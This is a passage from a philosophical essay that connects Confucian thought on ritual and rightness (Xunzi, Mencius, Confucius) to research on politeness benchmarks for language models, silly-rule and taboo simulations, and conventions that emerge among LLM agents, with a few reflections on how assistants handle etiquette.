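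With 100 dialogues, each percentage point is one dialogue, so most differences between models mean little. The types of error are more informative. Zhang and colleagues found that one model, Kimi, consistently recognised open rudeness but sometimes mistook mock politeness for genuine politeness. They reduced this confusion by giving the model definitions with instructions to look for a mismatch between the words and the context, which a reader attending only to tone would miss.

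Manners also include how one responds to other people's manners. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (*No Universal Courtesy*, 2026) wrote 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, ranging from deferential to insulting. They gave each prompt to five models three times, once with no earlier conversation, once after a polite conversation and once after a rude one, which produced 22,500 replies. They scored each reply by averaging eight automatic scores between 0 and 1 for qualities such as coherence, grammar and readability.

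In English, the tone of an earlier conversation affected Llama 3 most. It scored 0.639 after a polite conversation and 0.578 after a rude one, a difference of almost 11 per cent. The effect of the request's own tone varied by language. In English, plain commands such as "Explain quantum entanglement" scored highest on average across the five models, at 0.628, and friendly requests scored lowest, at 0.595. In Hindi, deferential requests scored highest on average. In Spanish, every model scored highest when the user was blunt and challenging.

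Mehta and colleagues attribute these differences to each culture's style of politeness, but the evidence for this is weak. They measure readability with a formula that Rudolf Flesch designed for English, so it may give skewed scores for the other two languages. Their categories are also doubtful. They give "Could you please help me understand how quantum entanglement works?" as an example of positive politeness, but Brown and Levinson would count such an indirect request as negative politeness. Of the eight scores, only the check for toxic language concerns the courtesy of the reply, so the experiment shows that models react to a user's manners but not whether they react properly.

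### What models learn from examples and correction

Gohari Sadr and colleagues also tried to teach taarof to Llama 3, which directly tests whether a model can learn manners from examples and correction. They set aside 105 scenarios for testing and compared three methods. The untrained model got 37.2 per cent right on the scenarios that call for taarof.

- **Examples in the prompt.** With 12 worked examples, one for each topic, the score rose to 57.6 per cent.
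- **Supervised fine-tuning.** Further training on labelled replies raised it to 59.0 per cent.
- **Direct Preference Optimization.** This method trains a model on pairs of replies, so that it becomes more likely to give the better one and less likely to give the worse one. The score rose to 79.5 per cent, close to the native speakers' 81.8.

Before training, Llama 3 answered an opponent's praise for a winning goal by saying that its team deserved the victory. After training, it called the win a team effort and credited the opponents.

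After preference training, Llama 3's score on scenarios where taarof is out of place rose from 63.0 to 70.4 per cent, or from 17 to 19 correct out of 27. With so few scenarios, it is safer to conclude that the model did not get worse than that it improved. Its score would have fallen if it had simply learned to refuse everything.

Further training on Persian text seems to help much less. Dorna, a version of Llama 3 trained this way, scored slightly below Llama 3 on taarof. In *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models*, Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat (2026) found a worse effect in a later pair of models. For each of 81 Persian customs and superstitions, they wrote one statement in which a person follows it and one in which a person breaks it. Six of the seven small models they tested were much better at accepting the first kind than at rejecting the second. Some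 accepted both standing up when elders arrive and staying seated for comfort.

Llama 3.1 8B rejected 73 per cent of the violations, but Dorna2, its Persian-trained version, rejected only 30 per cent. Dorna2 accepted 91 per cent of the statements describing proper conduct, compared with Llama's 63 per cent, but its average accuracy across both kinds of statement was lower, at about 60 per cent compared with 68. The extra Persian text apparently taught the model to recognise the language of Persian customs but not to detect violations of them.

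This fits the Confucian emphasis on correction. A child who refuses a grandmother's food too firmly finds out at once, whereas someone who has only read about taarof may not know what counts as too firm. Preference training provides similar correction, because each pair includes a worse reply. The comparison is not controlled, however. The preference pairs were all about taarof and the Persian text was general, which alone might explain why the pairs worked better on a taarof test. Gohari Sadr and colleagues also leave open whether a model that has learned taarof would be better at another culture's customs.

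### One expected answer

Most of these tests score a reply against one written expectation, but good manners often allow several different replies. Native speakers missed the taarof expectations almost one time in five. They may have made some mistakes, but many of their replies were probably acceptable ones that the expectation did not cover. Llama 3's 79.5 per cent therefore measures how well it learned to match the written expectations, which is not quite the same as how an Iranian would judge its manners.

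Some of the expected answers are debatable. In one of the Chinese dialogues, taken from an interview, an actor is asked whether he would play an ugly character, and he laughs and says of course. Zhang and colleagues label this mock politeness, but another listener might hear good humour.

Sijan and colleagues partly avoid the problem by accepting either of two pronouns where the annotators considered both proper, which happened in 157 of 590 scenarios. They also examined the probabilities that six of the models gave to each pronoun. In these ambiguous cases, five of the six typically put almost all the probability on one pronoun, just as they did when only one was right. Zhao and Hawkins found the same pattern in English. People's choices varied, but a model nearly always gave the same reply to a given scenario. A firm choice is not impolite in itself, since a person also has to choose one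 pronoun. But a model that makes the same choice in millions of conversations could make a varied custom more uniform.

The taarof test also stops after one reply, while the custom often takes several turns. Sakhaeirad and colleagues describe a guest who refuses food twice and accepts the third offer. A model could get full marks for refusing the first offer even if it would not accept at the right point.

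## Ritual as social coordination, and the use of arbitrary norms

The Persian custom of taarof and the three Bangla words for "you" could have been different, yet people mind when someone gets them wrong. Xunzi explained why a society needs shared forms. More recently, researchers have used simulations to study why some arbitrary forms might help a group.

### Xunzi on how ritual began

In chapter 19, which *Xunzi Excerpts* gives in John Knoblock's translation, Xunzi explains how ritual arose. He says that everyone is born with desires, and that people whose desires go unsatisfied look for ways to satisfy them. If they observe no measure or limit, they fight over the same things, which leads to disorder and then poverty. The ancient kings hated this disorder, so they established ritual and rightness (yi) to give people their shares. After that, desires neither outran nor exhausted the supply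 of goods, and the two sustained each other.

There are too few goods to satisfy unlimited desires, so people fight over them. Fighting makes the shortage worse, since two families fighting over a field are not planting it. A limit on what each family may take can therefore leave both with more.

Xunzi uses three verbs for what ritual does. Dividing (fen) means assigning roles, ranks and shares, so that people know what is theirs to take or do. Regulating (jie) means limiting how people pursue what they want. In chapter 22 he says that people cannot get rid of desires but can regulate how they pursue them. Nourishing (yang) means satisfying desires in an orderly way. In chapter 19 he calls ritual itself a kind of nourishment, as grain and meat nourish the mouth and music nourishes the ear.

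The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi* describes a village wine-drinking ceremony that involves all three. The host fetches the guest of honour in person, while the other guests come on their own. The participants then toast one another in order of age, so everyone gets a drink without having to push in. At the end the host bows and escorts the guest of honour out, which shows that people can feast at leisure without becoming disorderly.

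The ceremony also marks some guests as noble and others as base. Xunzi thinks this inequality is necessary, and in chapter 9 he argues that people with equal rank and the same desires would be bound to fight. But this argument shows only that people need some division they all accept, and equal shares would be one.

### Names, rituals and the first sages

In chapter 22, Xunzi says that no name is inherently right for a thing. People agree to use a name, the agreement becomes custom, and then that name is right and others are wrong. The philosopher Chung-I Lin translates the idea as "agreement-in-custom". Someone who calls a horse a deer is mistaken, even though people could have swapped the two words.

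The Stanford Encyclopedia gives two reasons why Xunzi's account of ritual is more than a theory of efficient conventions. First, Xunzi denies that an arbitrary set of rituals would work. He thinks the kings' rituals succeed because they follow distinctions that human beings draw by nature, such as those between old and young or male and female. Second, he expects rituals to form people's character, and without that they would be merely expedient.

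Some scholars disagree and think that, for Xunzi, people construct the Way, the pattern of living that the rituals mark out. They cite chapter 8, where he says the Way is not Heaven's or Earth's but what people regard as the Way. The encyclopedia calls this disagreement probably the greatest controversy in Xunzi studies. It supports the view that people discover the Way, because Xunzi repeatedly discusses natural patterns, such as the seasons, that people must respond to.

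It is hard to see why anyone would have made the first rituals. In chapter 23, *The Nature of Man is Evil*, Xunzi compares people to crooked wood that must be steamed and bent straight. He thinks people need teachers and ritual to reform them, but the first sages had neither, and he insists that they had the same nature as everyone else.

In chapter 19 of the Xunzi, the kings create ritual because they hate disorder. A selfish person could share this motive, since disorder makes selfish people poor too, but one clever enough to see the value of limits would want them only for everyone else. Xunzi gives a fuller account of ritual's origin in chapter 23, where it comes from the sages' accumulated thought and effort, as a pot comes from the potter's work. In chapter 17 he compares rituals to the markers that people set at dangerous spots in a river crossing. These comparisons explain fairly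 well how the sages could have learned which forms work, but not why they cared about the people those forms would later help.

Another possibility is that nobody designed the first customs, and people settled into them without intending to as they tried to get along with whoever was in front of them.

### A greeting game

Suppose Ana and Ben meet on the road, and each must either bow or offer a hand. The payoffs below are invented, with Ana's first in each pair.

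| | Ben bows | Ben offers a hand |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana bows** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana offers a hand** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Ana and Ben both bow, or both offer a hand, neither can do better by changing alone. Game theorists call each of these outcomes an equilibrium. Nothing in the table favours one over the other, so the choice between them is arbitrary, but it matters that Ana and Ben make the same choice, because they get 2 if they match and nothing if they don't.

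Ana therefore needs to predict what Ben will do. If she thinks he will bow with probability *p*, bowing is worth 2*p* to her and offering a hand is worth 2(1 − *p*), so she should bow whenever *p* is above one half. In a town where nine people in ten bow, bowing is worth 1.8 and offering a hand 0.2. A small initial majority can grow this way until everyone bows, without a sage to establish the custom.

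A group can also get stuck with the worse custom. Suppose an infection is spreading, so a shared bow is worth 3 to each person and a shared handshake is still worth 2. Ana should now bow if 3*p* is greater than 2(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above two fifths. In a town where everyone shakes hands, *p* is zero, so the first person to bow gets nothing.

Unlike Ana and Ben, who want the same thing, Xunzi's people are fighting over goods. Their problem looks more like that of two neighbours who share a grain store. If both keep to their shares, each gets 3. If one grabs extra, the grabber gets 4 and the other gets 0, and if both grab, each gets 1. Grabbing yields more whatever the other does, so agreeing on the shares is not enough. Suppose other villagers punish a grabber with probability *q*, and punishment takes 2 from the grabber's payoff. On average, grabbing then yields 4 − 2*q* against a restrained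 neighbour, compared with 3 for restraint, and 1 − 2*q* against a neighbour who grabs, compared with 0. In both cases restraint yields more once *q* is above one half. The villagers therefore need to know how reliably their neighbours enforce the norm, and an arbitrary custom may help them find out.

### Harmless rules as a test of enforcement

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule "silly" if people enforce it but following it has no direct effect on anyone's welfare. It contrasts silly rules with important ones, such as speed limits, where one person's compliance directly benefits others.

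Their example comes from an ethnography of the Awá, a people of Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a fire and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of the game with a shotgun. The one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers is mocked and does not socialise with the rest of the village. None of this is silly to the Awá, who associate cooking and fire with masculinity and divinity, and bright feathers with the spirit world.

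An invented example shows how such rules could be useful. A family moves to a village and has to decide whether to put its grain in the common store. Bystanders rebuke 80 per cent of all norm breaches if the village is firm and 40 per cent if it is lax, and the family at first thinks the two equally likely. If it sees one theft of grain and a bystander objects, the probability that the village is firm rises from 50 to 67 per cent, which is weak grounds for risking a harvest. If the family also sees nine people fail to bow to an elder, and bystanders object to eight of the ten breaches overall, the probability is about 97 per cent. The family would have learned just as much from nine more thefts, but thieves would have taken a good deal of grain.

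Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model works on the same principle. In each interaction, one agent is the potential victim of a rule-breaker and another is a bystander. Some agents always punish violations when they are bystanders, and others never do. The rule-breaker can tell which kind of bystander is present and complies only if the bystander is a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. Under a silly rule, the victim gets 0 either way. Punishers lose a small amount in every interaction by signalling that they are punishers. Agents do not know what share of the group are punishers, so they update their estimates as they interact, and they can leave permanently at any time. Ignoring the loss from signalling, staying is worthwhile if more than half the group are punishers.

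Silly interactions occur in addition to the important ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if signalling is free, the value of learning the true share of punishers falls to zero as silly interactions approach 100% of all interactions. By then, agents have already learned what they need from interactions where nothing was at stake.

They also simulated groups of 100 agents in which signalling had a cost:

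- **A stable group.** When 60 per cent were punishers and everyone was fairly sure of it, silly rules only did harm. Groups with more of them shrank and collapsed more often as the cost of signalling rose.
- **A loss of confidence.** The share of punishers stayed at 60 per cent, but agents became very unsure of it. With cheap signalling, about three quarters of the groups in which 90 per cent of interactions were silly survived for 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules that survived lost most of their members first.
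- **A real decline.** When the share of punishers fell to 40 per cent, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. This was the better outcome, because membership had become a bad bargain.

All this assumes that the same agents enforce both kinds of rule equally. Real villagers may punish missed bows strictly but ignore it when the elder's son takes grain, and then their response to missed bows would mislead newcomers about whether theft is punished. A simulation cannot settle how closely the two kinds of enforcement go together in real villages.

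### A taboo on a harmless berry

The punishers in that model already know how to punish. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that have to learn how to punish by trial and error.

Eight agents at a time move around a small two-dimensional world and eat berries, which come in 24 colours and are worth four points each. One colour is poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 time steps, when it reduces the value of further berries to one point each. By then the agent has eaten many other berries and can hardly work out which one poisoned it. Agents can also fire a punishing beam, which normally takes 20 points from the agent that fires it and 35 from the target.

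Köster and colleagues trained separate populations of 12 agents, each under one of three conditions. The first had no rules. In the second, an agent that ate the poisonous berry changed colour, which only the other agents could see, and any agent that then hit it with the beam gained 15 points. The third kept this rule and extended it to one particular harmless berry.

Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. They did learn with either set of taboos, because punishment followed soon after the mistake. Populations with the extra taboo spent less time poisoned, and for a while they also earned more in total, even after subtracting what they lost through punishment. Across ten periods of training, the extra taboo produced a statistically significant gain in the fourth, fifth and sixth, although the gain in the sixth was no longer significant after correcting for testing ten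 periods. The difference was clearest in the fourth period, where chance alone would produce a difference that large in about one in 2,000 experiments.

The order in which the agents learned explains the gain. They first stopped punishing agents that had done nothing wrong, then got better at punishing those that had, and finally began to avoid the taboo berries. Agents can use the same skill to chase and hit any offender, but they have to learn to recognise each berry they should avoid. A second taboo therefore gave them more practice in enforcement, and better enforcement made the important taboo easier to learn. When the researchers tested each agent in a room containing only an offender or a berry, those trained with the extra taboo punished the offender sooner and avoided the poisonous berry more.

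The benefit was temporary and depended on the setting. In an earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster and colleagues varied the number of agents, the number of berry colours and the delay before the poison took effect. The harmless taboo tended to help more when the world was more crowded or the poison was harder to identify, though not consistently. In both versions the researchers supplied the rules and a generous reward for enforcing them, so the results show that extra rules can help agents learn enforcement faster, but not how a group comes to have rules or to care about them.

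The berry game has one clear advantage over the greeting game because, as Köster and colleagues explain in a summary for DeepMind, simulations like theirs can capture choices that take practice to carry out. A payoff table lists "bow" as a single option, although a clumsy or grudging bow may offend more than none, a difference that would have mattered to Confucius.

### Conventions among language models

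The berry agents learned from pixels and points and had no language. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tests whether language models can settle on a convention by themselves. The paper mentions handshakes and bows as conventions, but its experiment uses a simpler naming game. In each round, two agents chosen at random from 24 each pick a letter from a list of ten. Each gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they don't. An agent remembers its last five rounds, and its prompt does not mention that it belongs to a larger population.

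For each of four models, groups of its copies came to agree on a single letter. Three of the four did so within about 15 rounds per agent, and groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. No agent aimed for a group-wide convention, so this is some evidence that shared forms can arise without a sage to create them.

The groups also favoured some letters over others even when single agents had shown no preference, so a developer who tested one agent at a time would not have predicted the bias. In one test with two letters, Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, not statistically different from an even split. By the third round, after agents had been through different runs of success and failure, they chose M 56.3 per cent of the time, and later rounds widened the gap.

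Agents that always used another letter could overturn a settled convention if they made up a large enough share of the group. That share ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and which letter the group had adopted, compared with about 25 per cent among people.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that the models may have recognised the game from their training text and reproduced its known outcome. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the literature contains no prediction of which letter should win. When they asked models about the game, every answer described a two-player game in which the best strategy is to stick with the first letter that works. Agents that rigidly followed that strategy in a group would have blocked general agreement, because different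 pairs start with different letters. This is a good answer to the claim that the models were reproducing a known outcome, but it leaves open how much their shared training helped them agree.

The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and later work makes the result look less simple. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar game with 12 small open-weight models, and conventions formed in ten of them. In five groups, all of the first 20 interactions were matches on the first name in the list. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent the list in a different order, these groups needed 75 to 129 interactions to form a convention, up from 50, which was the minimum his test could detect. They still settled on the same name, so the agents seem to have shared a preference for it from the start. Flint Ashery and colleagues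 had already shuffled their lists, and left out the letter A because models overwhelmingly choose it.

Copies of one model are therefore a little like people raised in the same household, and their agreement is weaker evidence of how strangers would come to agree. Formatting also mattered. The model Phi-3 formed conventions in 90 per cent of runs when Bin Tareaf presented the agents' persona as a sentence, but in none when it was presented as a table.

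Who interacts with whom also affects whether agents settle on a common convention. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 agents in fixed networks where each could play only with three neighbours. Centralised or clustered networks kept more rival conventions alive than decentralised ones. With longer memories, agents in the centralised networks settled down faster, but on local conventions rather than a common one. A simple rule predicted the agents' choices well: each agent works out from recent rounds what its partner is likely to do and does the same, which is also how Ana decides whether to bow. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) extends this research to populations too large for live models by replaying choice patterns extracted earlier from four models.

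Bin Tareaf's tests of punishment bear more directly on the silly-rule argument. In one game, four agents decide how much to contribute to a common pool, and in some runs they can also pay to punish one another. In human experiments, the option to punish raises contributions. Here it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models where he could make the comparison, and contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment. More practice in enforcement would have done little to help these groups. The models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so larger ones may behave differently. Still, a developer cannot assume that norms work among AI agents as they do among people.

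### What the simulations leave out

The simulations support part of Xunzi's account, namely that shared limits can leave everyone better off and that people need to know others will uphold them. The simulations also suggest that he was wrong to rule out arbitrary forms altogether. It makes no difference which harmless colour is taboo, or whether people in a town greet each other with a bow or a handshake.

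Xunzi thought ritual should also shape how people feel. The agents in the berry game avoid a harmless taboo berry because others will zap them for eating it, and they would presumably eat it again if the zapping stopped. Xunzi thought someone who has toasted the elders in order for years would feel uncomfortable pushing in, even with nobody watching. He also thought good rituals meet human needs, such as the need to express grief. The simulated agents have no such needs, and the researchers fixed their rewards in advance. Xunzi's view may be correct for people, but these experiments cannot test it.

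Leibo and colleagues' warning that sanctions can hold a harmful norm in place applies to these simulations too. Köster and colleagues quote the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whose examples of norms include wearing a tie, being kind to animals and eating the brains of dead relatives. The quotation comes from their 1992 paper "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups". If Köster and colleagues had put the taboo on the most nourishing berry, their agents would have had the same incentive to enforce it. The distinctions that Xunzi considered natural, such as the one between men and women, also felt natural to people who had grown up with others enforcing them.

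Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend that AI systems dealing with human customs learn which rules are important and which are silly. A system that cannot follow them all should give up the silly ones first. It should also expect dress codes to vary between places much more than rules against dangerous driving. The researchers also ask whether large numbers of machines that ignore silly rules would make it harder for people to see how well their group upholds its norms.

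The advice is sensible, but the two kinds of rule can be very hard to tell apart. Köster and colleagues mention communities in Latin America where cooks add a handful of ash to the pot when preparing maize. When asked why, they generally say it is their tradition. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a disease that can cause dementia and death. An AI system that judged the practice by its visible effects would have classified it as a silly rule.

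## Whether ritual answers to rightness

Some cooks add ash to their maize, a useful custom that looks pointless to outsiders. Other customs are harmful but look like good manners to the people who practice them. If li is only what a community does, an AI system that follows li will follow harmful customs too.

Whether li is only that depends on how it relates to yi (rightness). There are three main views:

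- Li is convention and nothing more. A system then needs only accurate information about what people do, and it has no grounds for calling a custom wrong.
- Li is convention that yi can correct. The system has to know the customs and also needs a standard for judging them.
- Li gives yi its content. What is right for people to do depends on their roles, and ritual defines the roles. A system that learned the rituals would be learning what is right, and could hardly criticise them from outside.

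Mozi, an early rival of the Confucians, argued that a practice is not right just because it is customary. But the convention view has some merit. The philosopher Ishani Maitra, whom Sarkissian quotes, argues that people can see their rules of etiquette as arbitrary and still be willing to follow them, because they value the social cohesion the rules bring. A relativist might extend the idea to morality as a whole. In *Well-Functioning Daos and Moral Relativism*, Sarkissian (2022) finds that the way of life in the classical Confucian texts has many of the features the philosopher David Velleman considers central to moralities in general.

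### The cap and the steps

In Analects 9:3, Confucius discusses two changes to court ritual. Li requires a hemp ceremonial cap, but people have started wearing plain silk. He calls this thrifty and does the same. Li also requires bowing at the foot of the steps to the ruler's dais, but people now bow after they climb them. He calls this arrogant and continues to bow below. Bruce and Taeko Brooks explain that someone who bows at the bottom is asking permission to go up, while someone who bows at the top has taken that permission for granted.

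Confucius judges each change by what it conveys to the ruler. He does not simply prefer the older convention, since he gives up the hemp cap. But if li were only what people do, the new bow would have become li once most of the court had adopted it. Mencius also thinks a whole court can get li wrong. When he advises the heir of Teng to mourn his father for three years (3A2), the heir's clansmen object that none of their former rulers did so, but Mencius stands by his advice.

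Still, Analects 9.3 is a narrow basis for a theory of reform. Sarkissian points out that it is the only passage in the book where Confucius accepts a departure from received ritual, that the change is trivial, and that other people had already made it. Eno notes that readers often cite the passage to show that li can evolve, provided that people understand and follow its underlying principles. Neither comment fits the view that li is mere convention.

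### Yi as the substance of li

In Analects 15.18, the exemplary person (junzi) takes rightness (yi) as essential and carries it out through ritual (li). Mencius 4B6 adds that a great person will not perform a ritual that is not really ritual, or a right act that is not really right. The first half makes sense only if "ritual" can mean both the ceremony people perform and the ceremony as it ought to be. The second half implies that people can be wrong about yi too, so consulting yi may not correct their mistakes about li.

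The distinction between correct ceremony and real li may be older than Confucius's teaching. Jia (2021), in *From Ritual Culture to the Classical Confucian Conception of Yì*, recounts a story about Duke Zhao of Lu, who observed all the proper etiquette on his state visits. An official from the state of Jin objected that this was ceremonial form and not li, because the duke had failed to keep his own state in order and protect its people.

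Jia argues that yi (rightness) itself grew out of ritual. Yi and the word for ceremonial form were originally written with the same character. It stood for norms of appearance, behavior and duty that depended on a person's rank and place in the family. As the old aristocratic order broke down, people began to separate the etiquette from the duties, and Confucius and his followers used yi for the duties.

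In this sense of yi, ritual can settle what is right. Mencius tells of a duke who, while hunting, summoned his gamekeeper with a signal proper only for a counsellor. The gamekeeper refused to come, though he risked execution (5B7). Someone who did not know the signals could not have worked out that the gamekeeper should refuse. Mencius concludes that yi is the road and li is the door.

Mencius also gave yi a second sense. He traced it to feelings of shame and dislike that everyone has, and distinguished acting out of yi from merely acting in line with it. In Jia's account, this made yi a matter of conscience as well as role, and Xunzi later tried to combine the two.

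If Jia is right, yi first got its content from li and later became a standard that could correct li. The view that li gives yi its content is therefore compatible with the view that yi can correct li, because people can criticise the customs that taught them to judge. A girl may learn fairness from her parents' rules for sharing cake, and later complain that her brother always gets to cut it. A language model might likewise learn from a community's customs a standard that counts against some of them, but being able to state that standard would not guarantee that the model applied it to its own manners.

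### Whom to serve first

In Mencius 6A4, the philosopher Gaozi claims that ren (humaneness) is internal and yi (rightness) is external. He loves his own younger brother but not the younger brother of someone from Qin, so love depends on him. But he treats old people as his elders whether they are from his own family or from Chu, so treating them this way depends on their age. He compares it to treating a white thing as white because of its colour.

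Mencius replies that we regard a horse as white in the same way we regard a person as white, but we do not treat an old horse as we treat an old person. He also asks whether yi belongs to the old person or to the one who shows respect. People enjoy a roast from Qin as much as one of their own, he adds, and he asks whether that makes the enjoyment external too. If it does not, Gaozi's respect for strangers does not by itself show that respect is external.

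The next passage, 6A5, tests the claim on a point of etiquette. Meng Jizi asks Mencius's associate Gongduzi whether he reveres his eldest brother more than an older fellow villager. Gongduzi says he does, but he serves the villager first when he pours wine, so Meng Jizi concludes that yi does not come from within.

Gongduzi has no answer, and Mencius supplies another case. A man normally reveres his uncle more than his younger brother. But when the younger brother represents an ancestor at a sacrifice, the man serves him first because of that role. Similarly, Gongduzi usually reveres his eldest brother, but the villager temporarily holds a special position.

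On the traditional reading, Mencius means the man's feelings change with the seating. Law (2024), in *Mengziʼs Reception of Two All-Out Externality Statements on Yì 義*, finds this hard to believe. Suppose a retiring professor is too ill to attend a ceremony and sends a grandchild to accept the honour. A former student may hand over the souvenir with great care, but will not start looking up to the grandchild. Law thinks Mencius can admit this, because such cases depend on ordinary ones in which the act does express the feeling. If people never served first the person they revered, serving the younger brother first would not honour the ancestor.

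Mencius, Gongduzi and Meng Jizi all take for granted the custom of pouring the villager's wine first. Even a newcomer with good feelings would not have known it. Even if yi has its source in the heart, as Mencius thinks, a person may need li to know what yi requires at the table.

### Xunzi's li-yi

Xunzi often joins li and yi into a compound, li-yi, which many scholars treat as a synonym for li. Sung argues in *Ritual in the Xunzi* that each half contributes something. Yi is the capacity to set self-interest aside and keep to ethical standards. Li gives people's feelings a form and an ethical content. A person needs yi to bring to a ritual the respect it calls for, and needs li to put yi fully into practice.

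Sung compares the effect of li to training in wine tasting. Anyone can taste wine, but someone who has learned the standards and vocabulary notices more. Similarly, on Sung's account, a mourner already feels grief, and the rites make it fuller and more precise as well as expressing it.

Sung's account explains well why bowing at the top of the steps is wrong, since the person who does it is putting himself forward. It is less helpful for objecting to customs that people keep up unselfishly. For example, a mother who teaches her daughter to eat after the men gains nothing from it and may sincerely think it is right.

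### A test for changing a custom

Analects 9.3 suggests asking whether any change to a custom alters what the act expresses or only what it costs. If only the cost changes, as with the cap, there is little reason to resist.

An assistant's greetings are an easy case. Opening the first message of the day with "Good morning, Mr Adeyemi" shows that the assistant has noticed whom it is talking to. Repeating the greeting in the ninth message wastes his time, and omitting it there does no harm. A first letter to a stranger, however, might seem brusque without a greeting.

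A conference organiser who uses first names for all the speakers makes the event less formal. But if the programme lists "Professor Hughes, Professor Lind and Maria", and Maria is also a professor, leaving out her title ranks her below the others. An AI assistant preparing the programme should restore the title or ask about it.

A disclaimer is supposed to be candid about what the assistant does not know. Shortening a paragraph about the limits of AI to "Check this dose with a pharmacist" keeps that candour and takes less time to read. Deleting the disclaimer from an uncertain answer about a dose changes what the answer conveys. Attaching a disclaimer to every answer, including one about the capital of France, also changes what answers convey, because users will learn to skip it.

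One complication for the test is that the effort or sacrifice an act requires is sometimes part of what it expresses. In Analects 17.21, the disciple Zaiwo wants to cut the mourning for parents from three years to one because a long absence would harm his studies, but giving up three years is much of what the mourning conveys. A condolence letter that someone spent an evening writing may also mean more to the reader than the same words from a model, if the reader knows how it was written.

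The other complication is that a saving for one person may mean more work for someone else. The Brookses observe that silk took a great deal of labour, much of it by rural women, so what Confucius approved of as thrift may not have seemed thrifty to those women. Similarly, a company that stops its assistant from asking clarifying questions to save computing time may leave users to correct the resulting mistakes.

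A more serious problem is that the test protects whatever a custom already expresses. "Miss" and "Mrs" indicate whether a woman is married, while "Mr" does not indicate whether a man is. Replacing them with "Ms" takes little effort and deliberately changes what the title expresses. Confucius rejected the new bow because its new meaning was arrogant, not merely because the meaning had changed. The test therefore needs a second step for changes that alter what an act expresses, which is to decide whether the new meaning is better or worse, and only a judgement about yi can decide that.

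### Etiquette that ranks people

Yi in the sense of role duty may give the wrong answer. Jia quotes a passage from the Record of Rites that lists ten human duties in five pairs. In it, fathers owe kindness and sons filial devotion; elder brothers owe gentleness and younger ones obedience; husbands owe dutifulness and wives submission; elders owe kindness and juniors deference; and rulers owe humaneness and ministers loyalty. The passage calls all ten yi, so someone who objected to the wife's submission by appealing to yi in this sense would be appealing to a standard that requires it.

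The texts do contain other grounds for criticism, including the idea that seniors and juniors owe each other duties. Mencius tells a king that a minister should mourn a former ruler only if that ruler took his advice, gave him safe passage when he left and kept his lands for him for three years (4B3). A junior could use this argument against a senior who demands deference but shows no kindness. But it does not explain why the junior should be the one to defer.

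Another is the rule in Analects 15.24 against imposing on others what you do not want yourself, which Sarkissian connects with working out what is right (yi) when no ritual applies. A man who would hate to be known only as Anna's husband has a reason not to introduce Anna only as his wife. But he could reply that a wife should not mind what a husband would mind, and then the rule gives him no reason to change unless he also sets aside the roles of husband and wife.

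Xunzi's account of reverence (jing) offers the most useful basis. As Sung explains, he thinks a good person shows reverence to the worthy and the unworthy alike, because it depends on the attention one brings to other people, not on their merit. It also doesn't require servility. On this view, etiquette could mark differences of role but could not treat anyone as beneath respect. This goes further than Xunzi did, since he defended ranks of noble and base.

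By that standard, deference to age is easier to defend than deference to men. People who rise for their elders can expect others to rise for them when they are old, but a woman who has to eat after the men can't expect a turn to eat first. Even deference to age can do harm if it affects more than manners. An assistant can reasonably help a young engineer phrase an objection humbly. But if it leaves the objection out of the minutes because juniors are not supposed to contradict their seniors, the team may build a faulty bridge.

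It also matters who chose the custom. If a woman asks for a letter to her father-in-law in the traditional self-effacing style, she probably knows better than the model what trouble a plainer letter would cause her. But if an assistant addresses a couple's invitation to "Mr and Mrs David Cohen" when nobody has asked for the old form, it has chosen to leave out the wife's name. Developers can check for such habits by giving a model pairs of requests that differ only in someone's sex or age. The taarof researchers did this when they compared scores for male and female users.

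### Whether li is only decoration

In all these cases a judgement about yi determines the answer. The silk cap is acceptable, the arrogant bow is not, and the wife's name belongs on the envelope. A critic could conclude that yi alone determines how one should act and that li is decoration. If so, a developer should teach a model what is right and treat manners as a minor addition.

The usual reply is that other people cannot recognise yi unless it takes a form they share. Stephen Wilson, whom Sarkissian quotes, imagines someone who privately decides that a handshake will express hostility. Nobody will understand the gesture. Good intentions can be misunderstood in the same way. If a model correctly judges that a bereaved user deserves respect, and shows it by waiting in silence for thirty seconds before answering, the user will think it has crashed.

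This shows that people need some shared forms, but not that their existing forms are good. It also applies only to acts whose value lies largely in what they convey. Someone who returns a lost wallet with a scowl has still returned it, and a correct drug warning can save a life even if the model words it curtly. A greeting or a condolence letter has little value apart from the regard it conveys, so getting the form wrong may defeat its purpose.

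The wine in Mencius 6A5 supports a stronger reply. Without the custom, there would be no duty to serve the villager first and no slight in serving him second. Li is therefore more than decoration, because it creates some of the particular acts that yi requires, much as a language supplies the words for an apology without settling whether anyone owes one. The view that yi can correct li still seems the best of the three, provided it allows for how often people need li to learn what respect requires. A model taught only general principles of respect would be unable to tell who should get the wine first.

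## When to depart from ritual: Mencius on weighing circumstances

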